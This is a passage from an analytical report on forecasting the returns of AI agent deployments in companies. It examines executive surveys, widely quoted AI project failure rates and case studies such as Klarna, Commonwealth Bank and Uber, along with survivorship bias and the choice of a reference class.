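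Outside trials, the figures for agents are larger and harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI, and METR's Thomas Kwa calculated that this implies a gain of more than two times for each researcher, but far less than eight. METR later examined the company's records for 11 weeks and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. An AI laboratory is also an unusual user of agents, since its staff know the tools better than almost anyone.

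Evidence from ordinary firms is closer to what a business case needs. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records of 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare firms that had adopted coding assistants or agents with firms that had not yet done so. Both kinds of tool made coding more productive, but the gain did not carry through fully to software output or employment. Code review limited the gain from agents, because reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The firms chose when to adopt, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

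Nearly all the trials above measured only the time one person spent on one task. Chen and Stratton's result suggests that forecasters should also consider whether the people who handle the next step can keep up. If an agent doubles the number of code changes but reviewers can check only 20% more, the company gets 20% more software, even if the forecast of coding time was accurate.

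## Surveys of companies and counts of failed pilots

A business case forecasts a result for a whole company, and the main evidence of such results across thousands of companies comes from surveys of executives. Some surveys cover how much AI has changed the whole firm, while others cover whether particular AI projects succeeded. Several widely quoted failure rates come from the project surveys.

### Small gains so far, larger gains expected

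*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of the executives reported that it had had no effect on productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the past three years. The average reported gain was 0.29%, and the executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years.

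These data are better than those from most surveys of executives. Central banks ran three of the four surveys. Staff recruited the American and British panels by telephone, and nobody paid the executives to answer. Yotzov and colleagues cite research in which up to 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of such groups were impostors.

The averages are still rough because executives chose among five answers, and the researchers counted "more than 5%" as 7.5% and a smaller gain as 2.5%. The 12% of executives who expected a large gain therefore account for about 0.9 percentage points of the 1.4% average. If they expected 15% instead, the overall average would be about 2.3%.

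A figure for a whole firm also hides the results of individual projects. In a firm with 250 employees, about the median in these surveys, an agent that saves ten invoice processors a fifth of their time frees the equivalent of two people, or 0.8% of the workforce. Even if the firm then avoids hiring two people, which would easily repay a £30,000 system, an executive could reasonably answer that AI has had no effect on sales per employee. The 89% is therefore not a failure rate for AI projects. It also includes firms that use no AI. If those firms gained nothing, the average gain among users was about 0.4%.

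Other research has found a much larger gain. The economics consultancy Cebr (2026) cites a Bank for International Settlements study of more than 12,000 European and American firms, in which adopting AI raised revenue per employee by around 4%. Executives may overlook gains of that size, or the study may overstate AI's effect, since Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive firms are more likely to use it.

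### Why a hopeful forecast is not proof of bias

A benefit ratio compares a forecast with the result for the same period. The result of 0.29 covers roughly 2023 to 2025 and the forecast of 1.4 covers 2026 to 2028, so their quotient, 0.21, is not a benefit ratio. Nobody asked these executives in 2022 what they expected by 2025, so there is no matching forecast to compare with the result.

They also had good reasons to expect more from the next three years. The share of British firms using AI rose from 61% in early 2025 to 71% around the end of the year, and the time British executives spent using it rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week. A firm that adopted AI in late 2025 would truthfully report no past effect and predict a future one, but an optimist would give the same answers.

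Yotzov and colleagues defend their reliance on executives by arguing that AI may be too unusual for historical analogies and that executives know their own firms best. This is a case for the inside view, and they support it with the executives' record on ordinary forecasts. Executives in the American and British surveys forecast their firm's growth for the coming year, and the researchers compare these forecasts with the results. They call the forecasts accurate, but the slope of actual growth against forecast growth is only 0.49 for sales (35,857 pairs) and 0.47 for employment (40,717 pairs). When one firm forecast sales growth 10 percentage points higher than another did, its sales grew about 5 points more on average.

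That slope is the multiplier to use in Kahneman and Tversky's correction, so even a good panel of executives' forecasts of sales growth should be moved about halfway towards the average. For AI the multiplier is probably lower, because executives see their sales every month but few have ever measured what AI did for their firm. The slope also can't reveal optimism that all firms share, because adding 5 points to every forecast would leave it unchanged.

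A panel survey would record each firm's three-year forecast for AI and ask the same firm three years later what had happened. The average gap between forecast and outcome would show how optimistic executives had been, and the slope of outcomes against forecasts would show whether firms that forecast larger gains gained more. Firms that closed or stopped answering would be missing, which would probably make the results look better than they were. The reported outcomes would also be executives' opinions about what AI had caused, unless researchers instead compared the financial accounts of firms that used AI more with those of firms that used it less.

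In June 2026 Yotzov and colleagues planned to repeat their survey questions every six months and add four more countries. British executives first answered in early 2025, when they expected a gain of 1.5% over three years, so those forecasts can't be fully tested until early 2028. By the end of 2025 the British forecast had risen to 1.9%. Executives may have learned that the technology was improving, or they may have postponed gains that had not yet arrived.

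### Perceived gains and revenue

In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 American finance executives. The core of the sample came from a survey that Duke University runs with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. Executives said how much AI had raised output per worker. They also said how much AI had changed revenue and employment, and the researchers subtracted the change in employment from the change in revenue to calculate an implied productivity gain. For example, if an executive credited AI with 1% more revenue and 0.5% fewer employees, the implied gain was 1.5%.

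| Year | Gain stated directly | Gain implied by revenue and employment |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, reported | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 2026, expected | 3.0% | 1.8% |

In 2025, about a third of the perceived gain reached revenue per worker. This ratio of 0.33 is a rough estimate of the share of freed time that becomes money, the last step in producing an agent's benefit. It is not a benefit ratio, because it compares two opinions about the same year.

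There are at least three explanations for the missing two thirds. Executives may overestimate the time AI saves, as METR's developers did. Workers may keep the time, as Suh and Oh concluded in Korea. Or the revenue may arrive later, the explanation Baslandze and colleagues favour. They point out that the gain executives stated for 2025 closely matches the implied gain expected for 2026 in all four broad sectors. But the executives gave both figures in the same questionnaire, so the match shows only that they expect revenue to catch up within a year. Baslandze and colleagues also list respondents' optimism among the limits of their data. Asking the same questions at the end of 2026 would show whether revenue did catch up.

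The averages also don't show how few firms report any gain. In their appendix, Baslandze and colleagues give a median implied gain of zero for both years. The main text gives median gains for 2026 of 1.62% for small firms and 2.41% for large ones, but these are probably means, because their average, weighted by the number of firms, equals the overall mean of 1.8%. The expected rise is partly explained by wider investment, since 59% of the firms invested in AI in 2025 and 85% planned to in 2026.

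### The productivity J-curve

The idea that revenue arrives late is called the productivity J-curve, after a 2021 paper by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson. Firms that adopt a technology with many uses must retrain staff, redesign procedures and reorganise data. Accountants treat this work as an ordinary cost rather than an investment, so measured productivity dips at first and rises later, like the letter J.

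Suppose 100 workers produce £10 million of output a year. In the first year, five of them spend all their time redesigning the work around an agent. Output falls to £9.5 million and measured productivity falls by 5%, although the accounts leave out the value of the redesign. In the second year the five return to their jobs, the new procedures work, and output reaches £10.8 million, so measured productivity is 8% above the starting point. That 8% gain overstates what the agent alone contributed, because part of it is the return on the redesign.

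The same delay affects the return on a single project. An agent that costs £100,000 in its first year and brings in nothing that year, £40,000 in the second and £90,000 in the third has a return of minus 100% after one year, minus 60% after two and plus 30% after three. A much worse agent that costs the same and brings in £10,000 a year from the second year onwards also has a return of minus 100% after one year. A survey covering the past 12 months counts both as failures.

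However, a delay in returns is still a forecasting error if the business case left out the J-curve. If the forecast for the first agent was £90,000 in each of the three years, the total forecast was £270,000. The company received £130,000, so the benefit ratio is 0.48, even though the project paid off.

Little evidence distinguishes a J-curve from plain optimism. If the J-curve is right, firms that started earlier should report larger gains, and the gains should follow spending on redesign. McKinsey's annual survey offers some support. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, report that nearly three quarters of the organisations that gain most from AI had fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. But only 92 organisations were in the group that gained most, and successful firms may have more money and attention for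 redesign.

The small size of firms' AI investments is evidence against a large J-curve, because a firm that has invested little can expect only a small delayed return. Baslandze and colleagues found that the median small firm planned to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026, and the median large firm $300,000, mostly on subscriptions, services and training. These figures leave out staff time spent on experiments, so firms' actual investment could be larger.

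Returns have not yet risen much with time either. In McKinsey's survey, the share of AI-using organisations that were scaling AI across the enterprise rose from 38% to 44% between 2025 and 2026, while the share of respondents who credited AI with any effect on profit stayed at about 37%. If gains followed within a year, the second share should have started to rise. The delay may be longer, and Cebr's model assumes that the full effect takes four years. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review updated to March 2026, the economist Imas sees the first signs of AI gains in national productivity data. But those data include the companies that build AI, so they are weak evidence about companies that buy agents.

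### People who forecast and then reported

McKinsey's survey comes closest to a record of forecasts and results. In mid-2025, McKinsey asked respondents whether AI would change their organisation's total number of employees over the next year. In May and June 2026, it asked what had happened.

| Effect of AI on number of employees | Expected in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
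| Decrease | 32% | 14% | 39% |
| Little or no change | 43% | 66% | 43% |
| Increase | 13% | 8% | 10% |

About 44 respondents reported cuts for every 100 who had expected them. The samples differ between the years, but Tinkoff and colleagues found the same pattern among the 552 people who answered both surveys. Respondents also overestimated increases, so part of the error was expecting AI to change things faster than it did, in either direction.

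The comparison counts organisations, not jobs, so it treats small and large cuts the same. A company that stops hiring may also see no fall in its total staff. In the British part of *Firm Data on AI*, executives who expected AI to reduce employment thought about two thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. The comparison also leaves out ways to turn saved time into money that don't involve changing staff numbers.

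Even so, this is useful evidence about optimism, because survey respondents have no project to get approved and nobody selected the organisations for their high forecasts. After overestimating the cuts once, respondents as a group raised their forecast to 39%. Forecasters who learn from their errors would normally lower their next forecast, though agents also improved during the year. Taking the outside view means multiplying the new forecast by last year's ratio of 0.44, which predicts that about 17% will report cuts in mid-2027. One year is a very small reference class, but the prediction can be checked against the next survey.

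### MIT NANDA's 95%

The most famous failure rate comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by the MIT Media Lab's NANDA project. It concluded that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI despite $30–40 billion of investment. Headlines turned this into the claim that 95% of AI pilots fail.

The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI initiatives, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences, according to PPC Land's *MIT reveals 95% of GenAI initiatives fail*. An early story in Fortune (2025) instead reported 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees. Five per cent of 52 organisations would be only two or three, and conference audiences and organisations that agree to interviews are not a random sample of companies.

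The test of success also differed between accounts. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quotes the report as saying that 5% of integrated pilots were extracting millions in value while the rest had "no measurable P&L [profit and loss] impact". Many projects fit neither description, such as one that earns a measurable £50,000. Fortune described the successful 5% as pilots that achieved "rapid revenue acceleration". An agent built to cut costs would fail that test even if it cut them.

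The denominator matters most in a pilot failure rate. For enterprise-grade systems, the category closest to agents, Rossman Partners' *State of AI Report by MIT* reports that 60% of organisations had evaluated one, 20% had piloted one and 5% had one in production. So 95% of organisations had no such system in production, but 80% had never run a pilot. A quarter of those that had run one reached production, so the failure rate of pilots was at most 75%, since some of the rest may still have been running their pilots. For general assistants such as ChatGPT and Copilot, over 80% of organisations had run pilots and about 40% had deployed one, so about half of those that ran pilots reached deployment.

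NANDA develops protocols for networks of AI agents. Fortune later pointed out in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) that the project might benefit from the conclusion that current methods don't work, though the magazine saw no sign that this had skewed the results. People repeat the 95% figure without checking its definition, as they do with the Standish Group's 189% for IT projects.

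### RAND, S&P Global, Gartner and IBM

People usually cite RAND, an American research institute, for the claim that 80% of AI projects fail. Its 2024 report *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* attributes the figure to "some estimates" and adds that this is twice the rate for other IT projects. RAND interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers about why projects fail but did not count how many do, so the 80% does not rest on a RAND sample or definition of failure. The interviews are useful for identifying causes of failure, such as misunderstandings about which problem the project should solve.

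S&P Global Market Intelligence, a business research company, surveyed just over 1,000 people at companies in North America and Europe. In 2025, 42% of companies said they had abandoned most of their AI initiatives before production, up from 17% a year earlier. The average organisation had dropped 46% of its proofs of concept, small trials of whether an idea works. News stories sometimes confuse the 42%, which is a share of companies, with the 46%, which is a share of trials.

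Abandoning a trial is often the right decision. Suppose a company runs ten pilots at £20,000 each, drops nine and spends another £100,000 deploying the tenth, which brings in £600,000. It has spent £300,000 and doubled its money with a failure rate of 90%. A company that deployed all ten would have a failure rate of zero by S&P's definition and would probably lose a great deal of money. The rise from 17% to 42% could therefore mean worse projects, more experiments or better decisions about when to stop.

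Gartner, a technology research firm, predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. The announcement cited a poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, but the poll was about how much their organisations had invested in agents. Gartner gave no record of past cancellations as the basis for the 40%, and the deadline is still a year away. The figure is one firm's judgment, so a company that used it as a base rate would be treating an inside view as an outside one.

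IBM's 2025 survey of 2,000 chief executives is much more relevant to a business case because it covers individual AI initiatives and compares their returns with the company's own forecasts. The executives said that 25% of their AI initiatives had delivered the expected return over the previous few years and that 16% had spread across the whole enterprise. However, chief executives rarely follow individual projects, and a return can fall short because costs were higher than planned or because benefits were lower.

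### The surveys of late 2026

McKinsey's August 2026 report on a survey of 1,719 people gives several success rates for the same organisations. Eight in ten respondents who use AI in their jobs said it had improved their own productivity. Only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and tax, and about 6% said it supplied at least 5% of those earnings and delivered significant value. Around four in ten respondents whose organisations use AI in supply chain management reported lower costs there.

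Some of this fall from 80% to 37% occurs because saved time doesn't always turn into money. Some of it probably occurs because organisations that don't measure AI's effect can't report one. High performers were twice as likely as the others to have a defined process for measuring the impact of their AI initiatives. The respondents also ranged from chief executives to junior staff, and many of the junior staff would have to guess at the effect on earnings.

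Genpact, which runs and redesigns business processes for other companies, published a survey of 2,005 executives in November 2026. The executives said that, on a weighted average, 49% of the AI initiatives they had funded in the past 24 months had delivered their expected business value (Mills, 2026, *Genpact Study Finds the Real AI Challenge Begins After Deployment*). Only 15% said their organisation had fully connected its AI investments to specific lines of profit and loss.

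The second figure makes the first less reliable, because in most of these organisations, whether an initiative delivered its expected value was at least partly a matter of opinion, often the opinion of someone who had supported it. The 24-month window, by contrast, tends to understate success, since an initiative funded in the summer of 2026 had had little time to deliver anything. Genpact's survey also covers more than agents. Although 79% of executives reported agents in production, the study's lead author, Elena Christopher, told Newsweek that some may have counted chatbots or copilots.

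The most common barrier to measurable value in Genpact's survey was difficulty in using the time AI freed, named by 46% of executives, though 77% said they had a defined approach to redeploying that time. This supports the view that time is hard to turn into money. Genpact also reports that nearly half of the companies in its top tier of maturity connect AI fully to profit and loss, compared with 7% of the rest. But it had just added value realisation to the criteria for the tiers, so the top tier would tend to do better on such questions by definition.

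*State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025), by the advisory firm ISG, compares results with companies' expectations by type of benefit. About half of initiatives were achieving the expected efficiency gains, but only one in four was achieving the expected return on growth. In the same study, 31% of prioritised uses had reached full production, twice the share in 2024.

IBM, McKinsey, Genpact and ISG all sell advice on AI, but they don't clearly benefit from reporting high success rates. A survey in which most companies struggle and a few excel is good advertising for an adviser. The direction of any bias in their surveys is therefore harder to guess than in a vendor's claim about minutes saved.

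### How the rate depends on the definition

The table arranges these results by the share that passed the test. The IBM and S&P Global rows come from 2025.

| Test of success | Counted among | Source | Share passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| User feels more productive | People who use AI at work | Tinkoff and colleagues | 80% |
| Company did not abandon the trial | Proofs of concept | S&P Global | 54% |
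| Expected efficiency gain | Initiatives | ISG | 50% |
| Expected business value | Initiatives funded in 24 months | Mills, on Genpact | 49% |
| Any effect on earnings | Respondents | Tinkoff and colleagues | 37% |
| Expected return | Initiatives | IBM | 25% |
| Expected return on growth | Initiatives | ISG | 25% |
| System in production | Organisations that ran a pilot | Rossman Partners, on MIT NANDA | 25% |
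| Any effect on sales per employee | Firms, including those without AI | Yotzov and colleagues | 11% |
| At least 5% of earnings, and significant value | Respondents | Tinkoff and colleagues | 6% |
| System in production | All organisations | Rossman Partners, on MIT NANDA | 5% |

In 2026, a person could truthfully say that AI fails 20% of the time or 95% of the time. McKinsey's survey responses alone give failure rates of 20%, 63% and 94%. The two MIT NANDA rows have the same numerator, five of every hundred organisations, and differ only in the denominator.

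### Figures that can serve as a benefit ratio

None of these percentages is a benefit ratio. A manager who multiplies a forecast benefit by Genpact's 0.49 assumes that every initiative that fell short delivered nothing, and the survey provides no evidence for this.

The rates that compare results with the company's own expectations are still useful, because each gives one point on the distribution of benefit ratios. If 49% of initiatives delivered their expected value, about 49% had a benefit ratio of 1 or more and the median was just below 1, which is consistent with the median of 1 for IT projects in the Oxford Global Projects data. IBM's 25% is based on a stricter test because it concerns the return, which also depends on costs.

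Unbiased planners who put the middle of the likely range in their business cases would also achieve a rate near 50%, since half of their forecasts should turn out too high. But because of the selection effect, even honest forecasts for funded initiatives should fall short more than half the time. A rate of 49% therefore suggests either that companies selected projects very loosely or that executives judged their own projects kindly. The second seems more likely because so few of them tie AI to profit and loss.

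The average benefit ratio depends on how far the other initiatives fell short, which none of the surveys measured. If the successes delivered exactly what companies expected and the failures delivered half, the average would be 0.75 at Genpact's success rate (0.49 + 0.51 × 0.5) and 0.63 at IBM's. If the failures delivered nothing, it would be 0.49 and 0.25. Successes that beat their forecasts would raise all four numbers.

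The rates near 50% are the better starting point for an agent meant to save staff time, and ISG's 25% is better for one meant to bring in new sales. McKinsey's 0.44 applies to a business case that depends on having fewer employees. The 0.33 from Baslandze and colleagues applies only to the last step, converting a forecaster's estimate of time saved into money. Using both 0.44 and 0.33 for the same agent would count one shortfall twice, since reducing staff is one way saved time becomes money.

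## Case studies of agents in use

Surveys report the share of projects that met expectations, but not how individual projects made or lost money. A case study follows a single deployment, so it can reveal which costs the plan left out, how long the system took to pay off and why the result differed from the forecast. It can't show how often deployments succeed, because the case wasn't chosen at random.

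### Fifty-one successes

Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson (2026), in *The Enterprise AI Playbook*, studied 51 AI deployments at 41 organisations in seven countries for Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab. They chose only successes. Each system had to be in regular use, and other teams or sites had to be able to adopt it. Teams also had to have relied on it for at least three months, and the company had to have put a figure on its value. The researchers interviewed executives and project leaders for at least an hour per company and also used internal documents. Most of the data come from the companies' own accounts, and Brynjolfsson co-founded a firm that measures the benefits of AI.

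Ten of the cases (a fifth) were agentic, meaning the AI completed multi-step tasks without human intervention. Their median productivity gain was 71%. The median was 40% for systems that did more than 80% of the work while people reviewed exceptions or final outputs, and 22% where people worked alongside the AI or approved each output. Most of the agents that Pan and colleagues surveyed relied chiefly on people to check their output, so 22% is probably the closest comparison for them.

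Even for a fully autonomous agent, 71% is a poor number to put in a business case. It is the median of ten cases, so it depends on the two in the middle. Part of the agentic systems' advantage also comes from their tasks, which were high-volume and had clear criteria for success and errors that someone could correct later. The gains are not all measured in the same way, either. At an insurance software firm, a project quoted at 5,000 hours took 600, and Pereira and colleagues apparently count this cut in hours as an 88% gain (1 − 600 ÷ 5,000). If 71% is also a cut in hours, a worker with an agent gets through 3.4 times as much work in the same time. If it is extra output per hour, the agent saves only 42% of the worker's time.

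Some reported results are still forecasts. A construction services company spent between $500,000 and $1 million on a system that orders parts, and its listed results are a projected 30% productivity gain and an expected return of ten times the investment over three years.

The cases show how much the time to launch can vary. One technology company launched an AI customer support system in six months, while a large bank said its own took several years. Pereira and colleagues attribute such differences to the organisations rather than the technology. Launch time has a large effect on returns. If an agent costs £100,000 and brings in £100,000 a year once it works, its return over three years is 150% with a six-month launch and zero with a two-year launch.

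### Work that the budget leaves out

When Pereira and colleagues asked what had been hardest to fix, 77% of the answers concerned change management, data quality or process redesign rather than the technology. That figure is a share of answers, not of spending. On spending, they cite earlier research in which companies spent up to $10 on redesign, retraining and reorganisation for every $1 on technology. At that upper limit, a business case that lists only £50,000 of software leaves out £500,000 of other costs.

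The interviewees consistently called the technology the easiest part. A sample of successes would produce that answer even if technology often caused failure, because it excludes projects whose models couldn't do the job. The researchers' list of what went wrong before each success is a partial check. Immature or faulty technology appears in 16% of cases, less often than organisations that weren't ready to adopt the system (35%), unrecorded knowledge (27%) and objections from legal or compliance teams (18%). Every project whose development method the researchers could identify had proceeded in small steps, but without failed projects for comparison, nobody can tell whether this makes success more likely.

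Earlier failures are also a hidden cost. Of the successful projects, 61% followed a failed AI project at the same organisation, and accounts of the successful project usually leave out what the failure cost. A translation company's first AI recruiting tool failed because the team had not allowed for bias and expected AI to repair a broken process. The company then mapped and fixed the process before building a new tool in about a month. A business case based on that month alone would badly underestimate the total cost, which includes the failed attempt and the work on the process.

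### An invoice system from plan to result

A large American logistics company receives more than 100,000 invoices a year for repairs to its refrigerated trailers. They arrive by email, fax and phone. Seven employees spent all their time matching the invoices to templates, checking them, entering them in the company's financial system and billing clients. The company's president wanted quick savings and an end to the backlog, and was willing to accept 80% accuracy.

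Most of the work came before the AI could be useful. The team found that most of the invoice templates were repetitive and cut them to a few hundred. Staff specialists then reviewed thousands of the system's outputs on top of their normal jobs and explained every mistake. Two junior IT employees worked on the project from the first day so that the company could run the system itself, and the president checked progress every week. The finished system extracts the text of each invoice, uses a language model to map it to a template, and enters the result in the financial software.

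The system went into production after eight weeks. Two employees now do the work of seven, and invoices take less than 24 hours. The system is 85% accurate, and the company puts the value at more than $1 million.

The staffing figures are plausible. At about 1,800 working hours a year, seven people spent 7.6 minutes on each invoice. If the system gets 15% wrong, the two who remain have about 14 minutes to correct each of the 15,000 faulty ones. The $1 million is harder to explain because it comes to more than $200,000 for each of the five posts, far more than a clerk is likely to cost. It must cover several years or include other benefits, such as faster billing. The president also planned to move the other five employees to the next bottleneck, which saves money only if the company would otherwise have hired people there.

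The hidden work probably cost a modest amount but was a heavy load over the eight weeks. If the specialists reviewed 5,000 outputs at five minutes each, they spent about 420 hours, which is more than a full-time job for that period.

Pereira and colleagues give neither the project's cost nor the company's forecast benefit, so nobody can calculate a return or a benefit ratio from the case. Most of their account comes from an executive at the technology firm that built the system. The system follows a fixed sequence of steps, which probably places it in the 40% group rather than among the ten agentic cases.

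### Klarna and its $40 million

In February 2024, a month after its AI assistant began answering customers and handling requests such as refunds, the Swedish payments company Klarna published a forecast that the assistant would add $40 million to its profit that year. Klarna also estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. OpenAI, which supplies the underlying model, published both estimates. In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski explained that the $40 million was the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for outside customer service suppliers and what it now expected to pay them. As he described it, the figure doesn't subtract the cost of running the assistant.

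About a year later, Siemiatkowski put the saving at about $40 million a year, according to theSkimm's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski*. The benefit ratio was therefore about 1 by the company's own account.

Klarna's accounts provide a rough check on the forecast. Fintech Takes, a newsletter, found in the company's share prospectus that customer service and operations cost $287 million in 2022, $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. The fall of $37 million in 2024 is close to the forecast, but costs had already fallen by $47 million the year before, without the assistant. If costs would have stayed flat in 2024 without it, the benefit ratio is 0.93. If they would have fallen by $37 million anyway, the ratio is zero, and if they would have risen as Klarna's business grew, it is above 1. Any saving measured against a budget has the same weakness, because it depends on whether the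 company would have spent the budget.

In May 2025 Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. Ivanova (2025) presented this as a reversal in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*. Kate Leggett, an analyst at Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and that the assistant couldn't handle complicated questions. Klarna reported no drop in satisfaction and kept expanding the assistant, which by November 2025 was doing the work of 853 staff and had saved $60 million. If that is the total since the launch, it comes to about $34 million a year, slightly below the forecast. If it is a yearly figure, it is 1.5 times the forecast.

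Klarna's customer service and operations cost $53 million in the third quarter of 2025, up from $44 million a year earlier, according to the company's results. Revenue grew 26% in the same period, so the cost per dollar of revenue fell only slightly. The best reading is that Klarna's forecast came roughly true for simple questions and that the company then pulled back from using AI on difficult ones.

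### Forty-five jobs at Commonwealth Bank

At the end of July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying that a new AI voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, ITPro reports. It withdrew the cuts in August. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs* reports that the bank had to concede that calls had risen, and that managers had resorted to overtime and put team leaders on the phones. In a statement quoted in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, the bank admitted that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations". The affected staff could keep their jobs or take voluntary redundancy.

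If the benefit was 45 fewer posts, the benefit ratio was close to zero. The bank's own figures also make its forecast look doubtful. A reduction of 2,000 calls a week is about 44 calls for each of the 45 posts, or about 47 minutes per call in a 35-hour week. Unless the calls were very long or created a lot of other work, the reduction could not have freed 45 people.

The bot may well have handled 2,000 calls a week while demand rose for other reasons, but the number of staff a call centre needs depends on all its calls. The union had also campaigned against the cuts, according to Information Age, so the decision to keep the staff does not purely reflect how well the bot worked.

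### Uber's budget

Uber, the ride-hailing company, underestimated what AI coding tools would cost it in 2026. It encouraged its engineers to use them, chiefly the agent Claude Code, and ranked the engineers by how much they did so. Bratton, in *Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets*, quotes the technology chief, Praveen Neppalli Naga, as saying that the budget he thought he would need was "blown away already". Angelo (2026), in *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*, reports that the money for the whole year lasted four months. At that pace, Uber would have spent three times its budget over the year. In the 2022 records of IT projects, only about 6% cost more than three times their estimate, though those records exclude running costs.

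Uber could not say what it had gained in return. In May 2026 its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was very hard to connect use of these tools to an increase in useful features for customers. The company had in effect rewarded spending, which was several steps removed from the benefit it wanted.

By August, Uber had four times as many employees using the most advanced tools but was paying less per token, the small unit of text by which suppliers charge. It had reused more of the text that models had already processed, changed the default model and shown engineers what their use cost. Rogelberg (2026) reports these details in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* and adds that Naga did not disclose whether total use had risen or fallen. With four times as many users, the cost per user would have to fall by 75% to keep the bill the same.

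Spending on tokens can rise while prices fall if use grows fast enough. Rogelberg cites the consultancy Bain, which found that the cost of tokens halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while the number consumed grew by 450%. Spending therefore rose to 2.75 times its earlier level (0.5 × 5.5). A company whose use grew at that rate, and which had forecast the price correctly but assumed constant use, would have spent 5.5 times its forecast. According to Angelo, Gartner expects this pattern to continue. It predicts that running advanced models will cost AI companies 90% less in 2030 than in 2025, but that agents will need far more tokens per task and suppliers will keep part of the saving.

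Returns also depend on how the supplier charges. With a flat fee, the supplier bears the cost of heavy use. Anthropic has moved from flat fees to charging for use, so a customer now pays more when its agents do more work or take more steps to do the same work. A business case for such a contract has to forecast tokens per task as well as the number of tasks. Few of the companies in the Stanford study seem to have worried about this, since more than two thirds of those that discussed their choice of model gave capability, not cost, as the main reason.

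Most companies publish neither a forecast nor a result. *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026) reports the mining company Freeport-McMoRan's claim that agents processed about $500 million of its invoices in six months and saved significant sums, but the company gave no figure for the savings. Kyndryl, a technology services company, spent its first year counting its agents, which was a poor measure of their value. Salesforce, which also sells agents, cut back from hundreds of agents to a few. The companies with public numbers are unusual, and Klarna was preparing to sell shares when it published its numbers. Their ratios of about 1 and 0 for benefits and 3 for costs are examples of what can happen and don't give a distribution of outcomes.

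### Counting the failed attempts

Survivorship bias arises when only successes remain to be studied. It distorts the return of a single project as well as the average of a group. Suppose a successful agent costs £200,000 over three years and brings in £500,000, a return of 150%. If the company had already spent £100,000 on a failed attempt, the combined return is 500 ÷ 300 − 1, or 67%. With two such failures it is 25%, and with three it is zero.

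Companies that never succeeded lower the average further. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies that each make a first attempt with these costs and benefits, 24 succeed and 76 fail. Half of the 76 try again and succeed, and the other 38 give up. A researcher who looks only for successes will find 62 companies. Of these, 38 (61%) had an earlier failure, the same share as in the Stanford study.

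| What the calculation includes | Cost | Benefit | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 62 successful projects alone | £12.4 million | £31 million | 150% |
| The same companies, with their earlier failures | £16.2 million | £31 million | 91% |
| All 100 companies | £20 million | £31 million | 55% |

The costs, benefits and number of companies that give up are invented, and many other combinations would also fit the 61%. But the 61% does imply that at most 39% of first attempts succeeded, provided the earlier failures were comparable projects and the sample is typical of successes. The share would be 39% if no company ever gave up, because 39% of the successful projects had no failure before them. Every company that gave up lowers it.

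A company about to make its first attempt should expect the return in the last row, since it doesn't know which group it will join. A company that has already failed once can't recover the lost £100,000, so it should compare only the cost and likely benefit of trying again.

One company in the Stanford study built an AI sales assistant in months because it could reuse the platform from its customer support project. A failed project may also leave work that later projects can reuse. If the £100,000 attempt produced a connection to the company's data that three later agents used, each should carry a third of the attempt's cost, and the return on each would be 114% instead of 67%.

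## Choosing a reference class for a new technology

A company that wants to count failures as well as successes has to decide which projects to compare with its own. An agent that helps an insurer's sales staff find new customers, for example, belongs to several groups with different records. It is an IT project, and about half of the IT projects in the Oxford Global Projects data obtained at least the benefit that their planners had forecast. It is also an AI initiative meant to bring in growth, and ISG found that only one in four of those was achieving the expected return. The insurer could also compare it with other insurance projects, purchases from young suppliers, or projects that boards approved in December.

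An AI agent deployment can be classed as an IT project or as an AI initiative, and the two classes may give different probabilities that it pays off. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that it affects every main interpretation of probability, including the one that treats a probability as a person's degree of belief. On Hájek's account, a probability always depends on a description of the case. An insurer can ask how likely the agent is to pay off given either class, but there is no single correct probability that is independent of the description.

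The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. This works when one class contains the other, as AI initiatives include AI initiatives for growth. Insurance projects and agent projects overlap, but neither class contains the other, so neither is the narrower choice, and the overlap may contain only three cases.

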